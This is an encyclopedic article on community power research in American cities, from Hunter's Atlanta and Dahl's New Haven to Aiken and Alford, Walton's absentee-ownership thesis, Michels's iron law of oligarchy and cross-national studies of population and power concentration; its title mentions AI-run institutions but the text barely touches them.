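# Structural correlates of concentrated and dispersed power in cities, and their possible counterparts in AI-run institutions

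## How researchers scored cities as concentrated or dispersed

Community power research, a branch of sociology and political science, studies who decides major public questions in a town or city, such as what gets built, who pays for it, and how the schools are run. According to *Critical Pluralism, Democratic Performance, and Community Power* (Schumaker 1991), the distribution of local power was the central concern of scholars of city politics from the early 1950s through the 1980s. Power is concentrated, or centralized, when the same few people or organizations decide most major local issues. It is dispersed, or decentralized, when many actors take part in major decisions and different actors prevail on different issues. From the 1960s, researchers compared dozens of cities to find structural correlates, which are measurable features of a city that vary with how concentrated its power is,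 whether or not they cause it. The same question now arises about AI-run institutions, organizations in which AI systems do most of the deciding and carrying out, whoever holds formal authority. There are arguments and proposed measures for those institutions but no comparable body of data, so most of the evidence comes from the city studies.

Two books established the contrast between concentrated and dispersed power. In *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter argued that a small circle of business leaders ran Atlanta. According to the summary in *Community Structure and Mobilization* (Aiken and Alford 1968), he held that other groups had to work through that circle or go without. The political scientist Robert Dahl found nearly the opposite in New Haven, Connecticut. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he followed decisions in party nominations, urban redevelopment and public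 education, and found largely different leaders in each. Public officials, not the economic elite, made the major explicit decisions, according to Stone and Whelan's summary in *Through A Glass Darkly*. The review *Democracy's Power Structure* points out that the mayor was the common link among these specialized leaders.

Neither book could establish why the two cities differed, or even whether they did. Atlanta had about twice New Haven's population and was in the one-party South, while two parties competed for control of New Haven's city government. The studies were also several years apart and used different methods. Any of these differences might explain the contrast, and two cities are too few to tell which ones do. Dahl conceded in his opening chapter that a study of one community could only explore the question. Domhoff's *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy* recounts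 that when later work on Atlanta and Dallas supported Hunter, Dahl's allies, who became known as pluralists, replied that Southern cities were unusual. Testing that explanation, or any other, requires the same facts about many cities. Clark's *Community or Communities?* (1967) therefore listed 26 items on which every future study of community power should collect data.

### Three ways of finding the powerful

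In the reputational method, researchers identify powerful people by asking informants who has influence. Hunter gathered four lists of leaders from civic organizations and other local sources, then had a panel of judges pick the top names (Rice 1982, *Who Rules in Local Communities*).

The decisional method traces who took part in particular decisions and who prevailed. Dahl selected issues, divided each into stages and recorded what people did at each stage. He counted people as leaders if they successfully initiated or vetoed proposals.

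In the positional method, the researcher lists the people who hold the top offices in government, business and civic bodies. The researcher then looks for people who sit on several boards, or for a social group whose share of the offices is larger than its share of the population.

Domhoff reduces the three to short questions: who stands out, who wins, and who sits.

Each method leaves the researcher a choice that can change a city's score. Researchers who identify leaders by reputation must choose how many names to include. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, asked how many "top leaders" there are supposed to be and what separates them from everyone else. A researcher who stops at ten names will describe a smaller ruling group than one who stops at forty. Raymond Wolfinger added that a list of names does not show whether those people are allies or enemies.

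Researchers who studied decisions had to choose which issues to follow. Polsby proposed choosing them by how people are affected, how many kinds of community resources are at stake and how much of each, and how drastically the outcome changes the existing distribution. Michael Aiken and Paul Mott replied that this still didn't settle what span of years to cover or how to sample issues. Rice, who reviews these exchanges, also reports John Walton's suspicion that a researcher's discipline determined the method, which in turn determined the result.

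The methods sometimes agree. According to Domhoff, all three led to the same conclusion in Dallas. In two small communities in New York State, L. Vaughn Blankenship found considerable overlap between the leaders identified by the reputational and decisional methods.

### Turning a case study into a data point

By the mid-1960s there were enough case studies on the shelf for researchers to treat the books themselves as data. A secondary analysis codes earlier case studies by other researchers and treats each city as one data point. Aiken (1969), in *Community Power and Community Mobilization*, did this with 31 American communities. He sorted their power structures into four types:

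- Pyramidal: one cohesive group leads on most major issues.
- Factional: two or more lasting groups compete for control, and each has a stable following.
- Coalitional: leadership shifts with the issue, as interested people and organizations combine for one purpose and then separate.
- Amorphous: no persistent pattern of local leadership is visible.

To code a city, the analyst reads the case study and notes who prevailed on each issue, whether the same names recur and whether the leaders cooperate or fight. The analyst then picks the type of power structure that fits best and gives it a number, for example from 1 for pyramidal to 4 for amorphous. A case study of several hundred pages becomes one row in a table, with columns for the city's name, power structure number, population, industries and form of government.

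Reducing a case study to one score loses much of its detail. Dahl considered five possible patterns of leadership in New Haven, rejected covert rule by wealthy notables, and concluded that the other four had all existed there in recent years. Before 1953, separate groups of leaders each controlled their own sphere and mostly left one another alone. A loose coalition of chiefs followed briefly. Then Mayor Richard Lee built what Dahl called an executive-centered coalition, with himself at the center of every alliance. The political parties fought each other throughout. Under the four-way scheme, the party contest looks factional, the coalition of chiefs looks coalitional, and Lee's arrangement was hierarchical enough to lean toward pyramidal. The coder has to choose one score, and that choice depends partly on which years and issues get the most weight.

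Readers can also disagree about what a study found. Kent Jennings restudied Atlanta in a 1964 book. Domhoff cites it among the work that proved Hunter right, but Rice says Jennings found pluralism where Hunter had found an elite. Two coders who read it in these ways would put the book at opposite ends of the scale.

Scoring the four types from 1 to 4 assumes that power is more concentrated in a city with two entrenched factions than in a city of shifting coalitions, which is reasonable. It also assumes that the step from pyramidal to factional is equal in size to the step from coalitional to amorphous, and nothing in the case studies establishes that.

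### Counting actors and their overlap

A same-measure study uses one procedure to measure power in every city in its sample, rather than coding other people's books. The best-known example is Terry Clark's study of 51 American cities with populations between 50,000 and 750,000. *Comparative Study of Community Decision-Making* (Clark 2008), the archived version of the data, describes interviews with eight prominent people in each city, including the mayor, the chairmen of both parties, a labor leader, a newspaper editor or publisher and the president of the largest bank. The interviews covered decisions on named issues such as urban renewal, mayoral elections, air pollution control and anti-poverty programs. The approach combines Hunter's reliance on informants with Dahl's focus on particular decisions.

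Researchers can use answers of this kind to list the major actors (people or organizations) on each issue and count how many appear on more than one list. A score needs to reflect both how many actors take part in each issue and how much they overlap between issues. Four invented cities, each with four issues to decide, show why.

| City | Major actors on each issue | Overlap between issues | Entries on the four lists | Distinct actors |
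|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | the same four every time | 16 | 4 |
| B | 6 | none | 24 | 24 |
| C | 6 | the same six every time | 24 | 6 |
| D | 4 | none | 16 | 16 |

In city A, the same four actors decide all four issues, so the count of distinct actors is 4. In city B, a different set of six actors decides each issue, so the count is 24. Rating cities only by the number of actors per issue would make B and C equally dispersed, although the same six actors decide every issue in C. Rating them only by overlap would make B and D equal, although each decision involves six actors in B and four in D. Counting distinct actors captures both differences.

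The count is an imperfect measure of concentration. Suppose city B acquires a mayor like Lee, who takes one of the six places on every issue. The number of distinct actors falls only from 24 to 21 (the mayor plus five others on each of four issues), even though one person now takes part in every decision. The total also grows with the number of issues, so researchers can compare cities only if they follow the same number of issues in each, and preferably the same ones. The count also depends on whether informants name organizations or individuals. A chamber of commerce is one actor if the informant names the organization, but five if the informant names its five officers. Influence that informants never noticed is not counted.

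Some researchers inferred concentration from census figures. Amos Hawley, in a 1963 article on urban renewal that Aiken and Alford discuss, treated a low proportion of managers, proprietors and officials in a city's population as a sign of concentrated power. This figure is easy to obtain for hundreds of cities. But using it to measure concentration assumes the link between social structure and power that researchers looking for correlates are trying to test, so it cannot be evidence for that link.

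### The five features under test

Population is the simplest feature and comes straight from the census. The samples cover different ranges of city size, so a pattern found in one may not hold in another. Aiken and Alford included all 676 American cities that had more than 25,000 people in 1960, while Clark's sample left out small towns and the very largest cities.

Economic diversification is the spread of a city's jobs or output across many industries. Researchers coding case studies can classify a place from its description, for example as a mill town or a city of mixed trades. With employment figures, they can compute an index. A common one is one minus the sum of the squares of each industry's share of jobs. A town with 80 percent of its jobs in a steel mill and 20 percent in shops scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. A city with five industries of equal size scores 1 − (5 × 0.04) = 0.80.

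Absentee ownership means that corporations or investors based elsewhere own a city's firms. The census does not record it, so researchers have to trace the owners of the main employers or rely on whatever ownership details appear in a case study. Ownership in New Haven was mixed. Olin Mathieson, a large outside corporation, had bought the old Winchester Repeating Arms Company and held property in the city assessed at $21 million, while the manufacturers Sargent and A. C. Gilbert remained in family hands. A researcher who must code each city as either local or absentee has to decide how much outside ownership makes a city absentee.

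Party competition is a regular contest in which more than one party or organized slate can win local office. Researchers can measure it by whether control of city hall has changed hands over several elections, or by how close the votes were. A single lopsided election is weak evidence of whether a city has party competition.

Reformed government combines an appointed city manager, nonpartisan ballots and a council elected at large, meaning by the whole city instead of by wards. Its opposite has an elected mayor, party labels on the ballot and ward representatives. Directories of city governments list these arrangements, so researchers can code them with little judgment and add the three into a score. *Community structure and leadership structure*, a thesis on 39 communities, used an index of this sort that Robert Lineberry and Edmund Fowler had devised. The index partly overlaps with party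 competition, because nonpartisan ballots remove the party labels that usually make that competition visible.

### What a correlation measures

Once every city has a power score and a value for each feature, researchers usually calculate a correlation coefficient, written *r*. It measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no such relationship. If high scores stand for dispersed power, a positive correlation with population means that larger cities tended to score as more dispersed. Reversing the scoring scale reverses the sign, so readers have to check which end stands for dispersed power.

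The square of a correlation, *r*, gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other. Across their sample, Aiken and Alford found a correlation of .54 between a city's size and its age, which they measured by the decade in which it reached 10,000 people. Squared, that is about 29 percent. Older cities were usually larger, but there were many exceptions. They also report correlations of .16 to .43 between the dispersion of power in Aiken's 31 cities and the federal money those cities obtained for poverty programs, urban renewal and low-rent housing. Squared, these are roughly 3 to 18 percent, and they call the relationship relatively weak.

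Weak correlations are hard to trust in small samples. In a random sample of 31 cities, *r* has to exceed about .36 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about .08 in a random sample of 676. Researchers also didn't choose the case-study cities at random, and often went to places near their own universities.

A correlation also does not establish the direction of cause. Aiken and Alford found that older cities were somewhat more likely to have partisan elections (.24) and a mayor-council government (.27). The same coefficients could arise because those cities adopted the charters that were in fashion when they grew up, or because cities with many organized groups wanted institutions through which the groups could deal with one another, and the institutions then kept the groups in contact.

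The features are also correlated with one another, which makes these figures harder to interpret. If older cities are larger and also have less reformed charters, a correlation between charters and dispersed power may partly reflect age or size. Researchers usually address this with regression, which estimates how one feature varies with the power score among cities that are alike on the others. Regression needs enough cities of each kind to compare, but five features, each recorded only as present or absent, already make 32 possible combinations, and Aiken's sample has 31 cities.

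## The view that size and economic variety disperse power

According to the argument from population size, an organization needs a minimum number of members to keep going. Suppose a tenants' association needs 200 paying members to rent an office and hire an organizer, and one resident in 500 is willing to join. A town of 10,000 people has only 20 potential members, so the association never starts, while a city of 100,000 has just enough. The same applies to trade unions, medical societies and neighborhood councils. As a city grows, more interests become large enough to organize, and anyone who wants to control every public decision has more organizations to defeat or win over.

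Economic variety makes those organizations differ in what they want and what they can offer. In a port city, shipping firms may want public money spent on docks while department stores want it spent on downtown parking. Aiken and Alford point out that issues also call for different resources, including supporting members, legal powers, wealth and information. A bank might therefore get its way on a bond issue, where financial knowledge counts for a lot, but lose a referendum on fluoridating the water, where votes decide the outcome. If no group has enough of every resource, none can win on every issue.

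### From city growth to centers of power

Aiken and Alford's theory begins with the "center of power", a coalition of interests or values likely to act as one on many issues. It is usually an organization, such as a corporation, the local medical society or the city government. In a 1969 paper on public housing, Aiken and Alford added that a center needs autonomy (control over its own goals, staff and budget), resources that it can exchange with others, and enough cohesion to present a united front. A bank's branch office is less likely to qualify because it is legally subordinate to a head office, but it still may.

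Centers of power grow out of divisions in the population. Ethnic groups, single-class neighborhoods and distinct industries all give people reasons to organize, and the same people can support several organizations at once. Aiken and Alford saw four possible sources of centers among Irish Catholic union members in one working-class area: ethnic organizations, religious organizations, unions and neighborhood groups. A census table would show these residents only as one block of similar people. Larger governments add more centers because the professional staff of their specialized agencies have policy aims of their own.

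The second part of the theory is that centers that deal with one another build up interfaces over time, meaning relationships that rest on past exchanges. Examples include joint programs between welfare agencies, a bank's credit records and arrangements between a party's ward organizations. From these dealings, people in each organization learn whether the others keep their promises, what position they are likely to take and what they will want in return for a favor. An interface can survive a change of officers and can lie unused for years before a new issue makes it valuable.

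Aiken and Alford illustrate this with two imaginary cities, each with ten centers, which can form 45 pairs. In one city, 35 of the pairs have long-standing interfaces, and in the other only 15 do. If a new zoning ordinance involves four centers in each city, those centers form six pairs. Assuming interfaces are spread randomly, an average of 4.7 of the six pairs will have dealt with each other before in the first city, compared with 2 in the second. The chance that all six have done so is about 20 percent in the first city and less than 0.1 percent in the second. Aiken and Alford concede that the second city could still do better on a particular issue, so they intended the model for comparisons across many issues and cities.

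They also compare two cities with 20 interfaces each, one with 10 centers and the other with 25. They expect the city with 25 centers to be better at getting collective decisions carried out, because supporters of a proposal can recruit allies from outside the groups first involved. That city has more potential allies, but most of them have no relationship with one another. Its 25 centers can form 300 pairs, so only 7 percent of the possible relationships exist, compared with 44 percent in the city with 10 centers.

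All of this concerns how easily groups can act together, not how widely power is dispersed. Interfaces can also concentrate power. Aiken and Alford note that two centers with strong enough ties would eventually merge into one, and in the 1969 paper they add that centers lose autonomy as their exchanges multiply. Ten organizations whose leaders have traded favors for fifty years could look a lot like the circle that Hunter described in Atlanta. As a city ages, closer ties between its centers may therefore counteract the dispersal of power that growth brings by adding centers.

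### What stood in for a count of centers

Aiken and Alford used population as a stand-in for the number of centers of power in their 676 cities, and a city's age as a stand-in for both centers and interfaces. They call these "gross indicators", and they did not count centers or interfaces directly. Because size and age correlate at .54, they treated them as operating jointly and did not try to separate their effects. The informative cases would be large young cities, which should have many centers with few interfaces, and small old cities, which should have few centers with many interfaces.

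To justify the stand-ins, Aiken and Alford used other characteristics of the same cities. Older cities had more children in private schools (.34), which they took as a crude sign of religious composition. Older cities were also more likely to be central cities rather than suburbs (.45), and they had lower median education (.44) and lower median income (.37). The correlations with city size were similar. Older cities also had larger councils (.41) and more city employees relative to their population (.48), which should give groups more points of contact.

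Some of these figures are poor evidence of variety. A median does not measure how spread out a distribution is. A city where nearly everyone is a badly paid mill worker has a low median income and very little variety. Aiken and Alford name the number of distinct industries as a source of centers, but they do not include it among the characteristics they use as evidence.

Aiken and Alford also assume that having more centers disperses power. They reason that the more centers there are, the less likely it is that any one can dominate an issue, and they add in parentheses that they are "assuming that community differentiation means fragmentation of power". They cannot test that assumption because they have no measure of fragmentation for the 676 cities.

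Studies that measured leadership directly offer some support for the view that size disperses power. *Community structure and leadership structure*, a thesis covering 39 communities, found that leadership tended to be more decentralized in larger populations, but concluded that demographic features in general predict leadership structure poorly. Robert Presthus, as well as Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman, found that a few influential people controlled many areas of local life in the small rural communities they studied.

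### Gilbert's 166 communities

Gilbert (1967), in *Some trends in community politics*, did a secondary analysis of power structure data from 166 American communities, more than five times as many as Aiken coded. In a random sample of that size, a correlation as small as about .15 would be statistically significant. But dividing the communities among the 32 possible combinations of features would put only about five in each.

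The archived data, *Comparative Study of Community Power Research, 1920-1964* (2008), cover the formal and informal structure of power, the type of local government and the dominant party. Gilbert also coded where new proposals came from and what part experts, elite groups, voters and minorities played. She added each city's population growth and density, and details of the original researchers' methods, including the number and scope of the issues they studied. An analyst can use these details to check whether power looks more dispersed in large cities because researchers studied more issues there, which would have given them more chances to find different people in charge.

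The data are less suited to testing whether economic variety disperses power. Gilbert's measures of the economic base mainly cover income, such as the median and the share of residents earning under $2,000 or over $10,000. Two cities can match on all of these even if one depends on a single mill and the other has many industries. She did record how population growth related to industrial growth, but industrial growth can come from new industries or from the expansion of an existing one.

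Another difficulty is that the community studies run from 1920 to 1964, while the income figures are for 1950 and 1960. For a town studied in the 1920s, those figures describe the economy a generation later. Trends over time are also hard to interpret because Hunter and Dahl each gave later researchers a method to copy. If power looks more or less dispersed in later studies, either the cities or the methods could have changed.

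### The one-industry town

Large cities usually have varied economies, so a correlation between population and dispersed power might come from either size or variety. One-industry towns help separate the two effects. If size disperses power, a steel city of 150,000 should have about as many independent centers of power as any other city of that size. If variety does, the steel city should look more like a small mill town, and a small market town with dozens of unrelated businesses should have more centers than its population would suggest.

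Aiken and Alford's requirement of autonomy gives a good reason to expect economic variety to matter. They propose measuring an organization's autonomy partly by how many outsiders its leaders must take into account and how severely those outsiders can punish them. In a town where one mill provides most of the jobs, the newspaper might depend on advertisers who sell to mill families, the churches on large donations from mill managers, and the local government on the mill's property taxes. The town could have thirty organizations but very few centers of power, because most of their leaders cannot risk a quarrel with the mill.

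This argument is about dependence on one employer, which the usual index of diversification does not measure. The steel town with 80 percent of its jobs in one mill scored 0.32, and a town where eight competing mills split that 80 percent equally would get the same score. Calculating the index from each employer's share of jobs instead of each industry's gives about 0.36 for the first town and 0.92 for the second, if the individual shops are too small to affect the result. The usual index can also miss concentrated control, since a city with five equal industries keeps its high score even if one holding company controls all of them.

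A dominant employer may also provoke opposition. Aiken and Alford expected to find the fewest centers of power in a young, small, middle-class residential suburb. Its residents are fairly comfortable and have less reason to organize, and commercial, industrial and neighborhood interests do not conflict there. A mill town has at least a company, and often a union strong enough to oppose it. However, a town with two opposed camps is very different from one in which different actors prevail on different issues, and would probably count as factional in Aiken's scheme.

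Research on premodern societies supports the idea that dependence can matter more than size. The Independent Media Institute's *Scale Raises the Ceiling but Fiscal Foundations Determine Whether Autocracy or Democracy* (2026) summarizes a study in *Science Advances* of 31 such societies, which drew on 40 archaeological cases. Population correlated only weakly with the concentration of power. The source of a government's revenue mattered more. Societies with broad internal taxation tended to share power more widely, while those that relied on income a few people could monopolize, such as mineral wealth or long-distance trade, tended to be autocratic. The parallel with a mill town is loose, because those rulers controlled the revenue themselves, while a mill town's officials depend on a private company for it. The findings are still a reason to ask who pays for a city's government as well as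 how many industries the city has.

For American cities, the evidence on size is better than on variety. Aiken and Alford's explanatory variables did not include a measure of industrial variety, and Gilbert's income figures are not a substitute for one. A direct test would compare large one-industry cities with small diversified ones, using the same measure of power in all of them.

### The same claim about countries

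Political scientists have since extended the argument about size from cities to countries. In *A general theory of power concentration* (2018), Gerring, Maguire and Jaeger argue that authority is less concentrated in populous countries, and suggest that this may be a "ubiquitous 'law' of politics". They propose two mechanisms, heterogeneity and trust. A larger population contains more groups with different demands, which is close to Aiken and Alford's reasoning. People in a large country are also less likely to know those who govern them, so they have more reason to want power divided.

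Their analyses include most sovereign states and go back to the 19th century. An earlier draft of the work used 19 indicators of how concentrated or dispersed power is, each covering 103 to 197 countries. The vertical indicators concern the division of power between national and lower levels of government, and the horizontal ones concern its division within the national government. Each regression estimated how one indicator varied with the logarithm of population among countries that were similar in income, urbanization, region, legal origin and several other respects.

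In the main set of regressions, all 19 indicators varied with population in the expected direction, and 17 of the relationships were significant at the 5 percent level. The coefficients varied considerably in size. The table gives five of them, with each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the expected difference between two otherwise similar countries when one has ten times the population of the other, assuming the regressions used the natural logarithm of population.

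| Indicator | Coefficient on log population | Difference for ten times the population | Same difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of public revenue raised below national level | 0.080 | +0.18 | +0.76 |
| Strength of a second legislative chamber | 0.061 | +0.14 | +0.43 |
| Strength of legislative committees | 0.027 | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Checks and balances | 0.022 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
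| Capital city's share of the population | −0.033 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

The negative figure for the capital city also fits the theory, because Gerring and his co-authors treat a large capital as a sign of concentrated power.

The results weaken under a stricter test. Population might be correlated with dispersed power because a third factor affects both, so the draft used only the part of the variation in population that land area and the share of arable land could predict. Nine of the 19 relationships remained significant at the 5 percent level: those for five of the six vertical indicators, three of the twelve horizontal ones, and the capital city's share of the population, which belongs to both groups. The horizontal indicators are the closer comparison with cities, since Hunter and Dahl disagreed about how many people share control within one community. A large country may need regional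 governments simply because it covers so much land, a problem few cities face.

The method also depends on land area affecting the concentration of power only through population, which there is reason to doubt. Five earlier cross-national studies, with samples of 39 to 66 countries, included six relevant analyses. Land area predicted dispersed power in four of them, and population did in two.

The draft offers only a rough way to separate size from variety. When the regressions also controlled for ethnic and linguistic diversity and the level of electoral democracy, the coefficient for federalism fell from 1.03 to 0.36 and the one for revenue from 0.080 to 0.048. The coefficient for a second legislative chamber changed little, from 0.061 to 0.055. Diversity may explain part of the effect of size on federalism and very little of its effect on legislatures. But the two controls were added together,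 so the change could equally be due to differences in democracy.

Gerring and Veenendaal (2020) return to the same argument in *Concentration*, a chapter of their book on population and politics, and report that most of their analyses support it. However, most of these country measures describe formal institutions, and community power researchers began by asking whether formal institutions show who actually decides. For example, one family can control both chambers of a legislature. The 19 indicators also do not vary closely together. The strongest common pattern among them accounts for only about a quarter of their total variation, so it is risky to treat power concentration as a single quantity that falls as population rises.

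### Michels's objection

The sociologist Robert Michels concluded instead that size concentrates power in *Political Parties* (1911), a study of European socialist parties and trade unions. He chose organizations whose members believed in democracy, reasoning that if a few leaders controlled even these, the cause must lie in organization itself. Thousands of members cannot meet every week to negotiate with employers or manage funds, so they appoint full-time officers. The officers gain experience that ordinary members lack, and they control the organization's money, newspaper and internal information. Most members are busy and leave decisions to them. After some years the officers are hard to replace, and they have salaries and positions to protect. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

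According to Who Rules America's *Power Structure Research*, Hunter and the sociologist C. Wright Mills believed that more egalitarian and participatory arrangements were possible, and were disappointed that their own research pointed to powerful elites. Michels's argument is relevant here even without the claim that elites are inevitable, because large organizations often end up under the control of their officers.

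Michels and the supporters of the size argument can both be right, because they are his claim about how far members control a group's leaders and their claim about how many independent groups a city has. Two cities could have the same twelve major organizations, prevailing on the same issues, but in one city members regularly vote officers out, while in the other the same twelve presidents have served unopposed for twenty years. A count of the organizations active on each issue would give both cities the same score. Telling them apart would require facts such as how often officers face a contested election and how often members overrule them.

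Aiken and Alford's definition of a center of power makes oligarchy within organizations harder to see. One of its three requirements is cohesion, which exists in a weaker form when spokesmen do not fear internal opposition but cannot mobilize active support. Michels would have called this oligarchy. A union whose members argue openly and sometimes reject their leaders' recommendations is less cohesive, so it would count as less of a center than a union with passive members and a secure president. Aiken and Alford recognized, however, that leaders can sacrifice an organization's goals to their own, and they suggested investigating which types of organization are most vulnerable to this.

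Growth can disperse power among organizations while concentrating it within them. Suppose a city's population increases tenfold, the share of residents who belong to organizations stays the same, and the number of organizations doubles. The average organization is then five times as large. More groups can keep any one of them from controlling every issue, but each is more likely to need full-time officers. If the number of organizations also grew tenfold, their average size would not change and Michels's argument would be weaker. Population figures alone don't show which case applies.

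Having more groups might also restrain the leaders of each one, because dissatisfied members can leave for a rival. This works best where a rival is easy to join or start, as with neighborhood associations or political clubs, and much less well for workers whose plant has only one union.

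## The view that outside ownership breaks up local control

Aiken and Alford's explanation depends on how many organized groups a city has. The sociologist John Walton looked instead at where those groups get their money and instructions. In *The Vertical Axis of Community Organization and the Structure of Power* (1967), he argued that local leadership becomes more competitive as a city's firms, agencies and parties become accountable to organizations outside the city. Walton was developing an idea from the sociologist Roland Warren, who published a note on the analysis in the same issue.

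Warren distinguished a community's horizontal ties, which connect local organizations to one another, from its vertical ties, which connect them to outside systems. Given and Mitchell, who applied the idea to two small communities in southern Ohio, cite branch plants of absentee-owned corporations and local units of national health organizations as examples of organizations with vertical ties. A branch manager may live in the town and belong to its Rotary Club, but still has to do what head office expects. Warren warned that communities lose autonomy as decisions move elsewhere. Walton argues that vertical ties can also weaken a local elite's control.

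That hold depends on other residents needing resources that the elite controls. In the Ohio community that Given and Mitchell called Riverview, informants repeatedly named six people as generally influential, and all six held posts in a bank, a business or the hospital. No industry in the county employed more than 75 people. A resident who wanted to oppose these six on a school bond might have depended on one of them for a loan, a job or customers.

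Outside ties can weaken local control in two ways. If a national corporation buys the largest local business, the former owner no longer decides whom it hires or where it banks. Challengers may also find backers whom local leaders cannot punish, such as a national union that pays an organizer, a federal agency that funds a housing authority, or a state party that finances a candidate. But a corporation can buy the business without any outside group helping the former owner's opponents.

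There is some evidence that local leaders lose resources. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes a study of Rochester, New York, where companies gave less to local causes and did less of their banking locally after mergers. The conglomerate Gulf & Western insisted that the firms it acquired move their accounts from local banks to Chase Manhattan in New York City. This weakened local bankers, but it also left less local money for anyone who wanted to compete with them.

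Walton would expect local leadership to become more competitive when an outside corporation buys a locally owned factory. Aiken and Alford's theory implies that the city may instead lose a center of power. They required a center of power to have autonomy, and a branch plant often has little.

### Walton's surveys of the case studies

Walton tested his ideas by secondary analysis. His 1966 article *Substance and Artifact* reviewed 33 studies covering 55 communities, according to Given and Mitchell, and he published another survey in 1970. He sorted communities into the same four types that Aiken used, from pyramidal to amorphous, and looked for features that were more common where leaders competed.

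"Competitive" is a broader term than "dispersed" because it also covers a town split between two lasting factions. If outside ownership only adds a second faction to a mill town, such as a national union opposing a national corporation, the town's power structure becomes more competitive, but most residents have no more influence than before.

Walton's surveys are usually credited with finding that competitive power structures were more common in places with absentee-owned firms and competing political parties, while neither population size nor economic diversity made a clear difference. If so, the finding contradicts the view that size and economic diversity disperse power. A large city of locally owned firms should then have a fairly concentrated power structure and a small town full of branch plants should have a competitive one, which is the reverse of what the size explanation predicts.

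The evidence against a link with size is weaker than the evidence for a link with ownership. In a random sample of 55 communities, a true correlation of .2 between size and dispersed power would reach statistical significance only about three times in ten, so failing to find an effect of size is weak evidence that there is none. *Community structure and leadership structure*, which partly replicated comparisons by Clark in 1971 and by Grimes, Bonjean and Lineberry in 1972, did find a significant correlation.

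A different weakness of the link with ownership is that case studies tend to mention who owns the factories when the researcher thinks it matters. A researcher who found local businessmen at odds with a branch manager would have had good reason to record that an outside corporation owned the plant, while one who found a united business elite might not have checked who owned the factories. That would produce a correlation between recorded absentee ownership and competition even if actual ownership made no difference. Walton also examined how researchers' methods affected their conclusions, which raises a problem for all the secondary analyses.

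Size and outside ownership could also be parts of one process. Larger cities may attract more branch plants, federal offices and national unions, in which case population would partly be a proxy for vertical ties. The federal money in Aiken and Alford's research is itself a vertical tie. They treated dispersed power as something that might help a city obtain federal programs, but on Walton's reasoning the programs could also disperse power by paying for new local organizations. The federal poverty program began in 1964, however, so it cannot explain a power structure observed in the 1950s.

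### The threat to leave

An outside owner can also concentrate power. A family that owns a mill, a large house and shares in the local bank loses a lot if the town declines. A corporation with plants in several states loses much less, so it can more credibly threaten to leave. If the town has no other large employer, officials may give the corporation what it wants even if its manager never attends a council meeting. Marshall Goldstein linked outside ownership and concentrated power in his 1962 essay *Absentee Ownership and Monolithic Power Structures*.

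In *Power at the Local Level*, Domhoff argues that manufacturers' ability to move explains why community power researchers seldom found industrial executives among a city's top leaders. He says landowners, developers, banks and the local newspaper usually run cities because they profit when local land becomes more valuable. Manufacturers sell in wider markets and can move production out of a city that becomes too expensive. They fund political campaigns and advertising for the city, but their main influence comes from the landowners' fear of losing them.

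The New York Review of Books essay gives Savannah, Georgia, as an example. The paper company Union Camp arrived there in 1935, during the Depression, and the city agreed to pay part of its legal costs in pollution cases. Decades later, the city still avoided imposing strict rules for fear that the company would leave. Union Camp's director of air and water pollution had drafted the state's air pollution law. A 1950 state law created industrial zones that Savannah could never annex, which, by the essay's estimate, saved the company $3–4 million a year in local taxes. When someone asked the company's manager whether industrial pumping might exhaust the area's underground water, he said that he didn't know and that he wouldn't be there.

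The threat can work even if the company would probably stay. Suppose moving a plant would cost $5 million and the town's proposed smoke controls would cost $1 million. The company would lose $4 million by moving just to avoid the controls, but officials who don't know either figure may drop the controls anyway. Domhoff reports that most studies of plant location found local taxes and environmental laws to be minor considerations, well behind avoiding unions and getting cheap raw materials. If so, cities have often made concessions to prevent unlikely moves.

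But a dominant employer can also be a local firm, as DuPont was in Delaware. According to the same essay, DuPont employed 11 percent of the state's workforce, people connected with the firm or the family made up a quarter of the legislature, and the family's holding company owned the publisher of the state's two largest newspapers. DuPont's power came partly from local roots, which absentee owners lack. Like Union Camp, it was also large relative to the place where it operated.

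*The Configuration of Local Economic Power and Civic Participation* (2006) defines economic concentration as a few corporate establishments or industries dominating a local economy, wherever their owners live. It argues that such concentration produces a monolithic power structure and civic apathy because the corporations' needs override those of residents. On this view, selling a plant to an outside corporation would change little if the plant dominated the town both before and after the sale.

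### Small-business and big-business cities

The best-known comparison of local and outside ownership makes it hard to separate the effects of ownership from those of firm size. In *Small business and civic welfare*, a report to a Senate committee, Mills and Ulmer (1946) compared three pairs of cities. In each pair, a few large absentee-owned firms provided most of the industrial jobs in one city, while the other city's economy consisted of many smaller, locally owned firms.

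According to the New York Review of Books essay, the big-business cities had grown in sudden jumps, with real estate booms, sprawling suburbs and expensive municipal services. The small-business cities had grown more steadily, had better housing and spent less on running the city. On average, more than twice as many people earned over $10,000 in the small-business cities as in the big-business ones. About a quarter of workers in the small-business cities were proprietors or corporate officials, while only 3 percent in the big-business cities were self-employed, although these two categories do not quite match. Mills and Ulmer also compared death rates, libraries, parks, school spending and home ownership, and Mills concluded that big business tended to lower civic welfare and small business to raise it.

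These figures measure how well people lived, not who held power, but they suggest one way ownership could matter. In a city with many proprietors, many people can speak against the mayor or the largest firm without risking their jobs. Hawley's census measure would probably classify the big-business cities as concentrated, but it rests on the same assumption about proprietors, and three pairs of cities is a very small sample.

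Irving Fowler's 1958 study of 30 small cities in New York State reached a different conclusion. Clelland (1960) reports in *Economic Dominance and Community Power in a Middle-Sized City* that Fowler found absentee-owned corporations did not dominate local decisions and, if anything, raised a city's welfare score. The New York Review of Books essay overlooks Fowler's larger sample in claiming that nobody had done a comparable study since Mills.

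Clelland found four positions in the research of the time on whether big corporations dominated towns and whether they harmed local welfare. Roland Pellegrin and Charles Coates described a large Southern city, "Bigtown", where corporate executives dominated but generally worked for the community's benefit. Mills and Ulmer thought that big corporations dominated and did harm, while Fowler thought that they did neither. W. Lloyd Warner and J. O. Low thought that executives did harm by taking no interest in the town, which left it without effective leaders. A poor welfare score is therefore consistent with either corporate control or corporate neglect.

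Lyson's *Big Business and Community Welfare* (2006) returned to Mills and Ulmer's question using American counties that depended on manufacturing. It used partial correlations, which allow for other features much as regression does, to separate the effects of big business, civic engagement and the independent middle class. Counties with smaller and more varied enterprises did better. This supports Mills and Ulmer against Fowler on welfare, but the study compares the size and variety of firms more than where their owners live.

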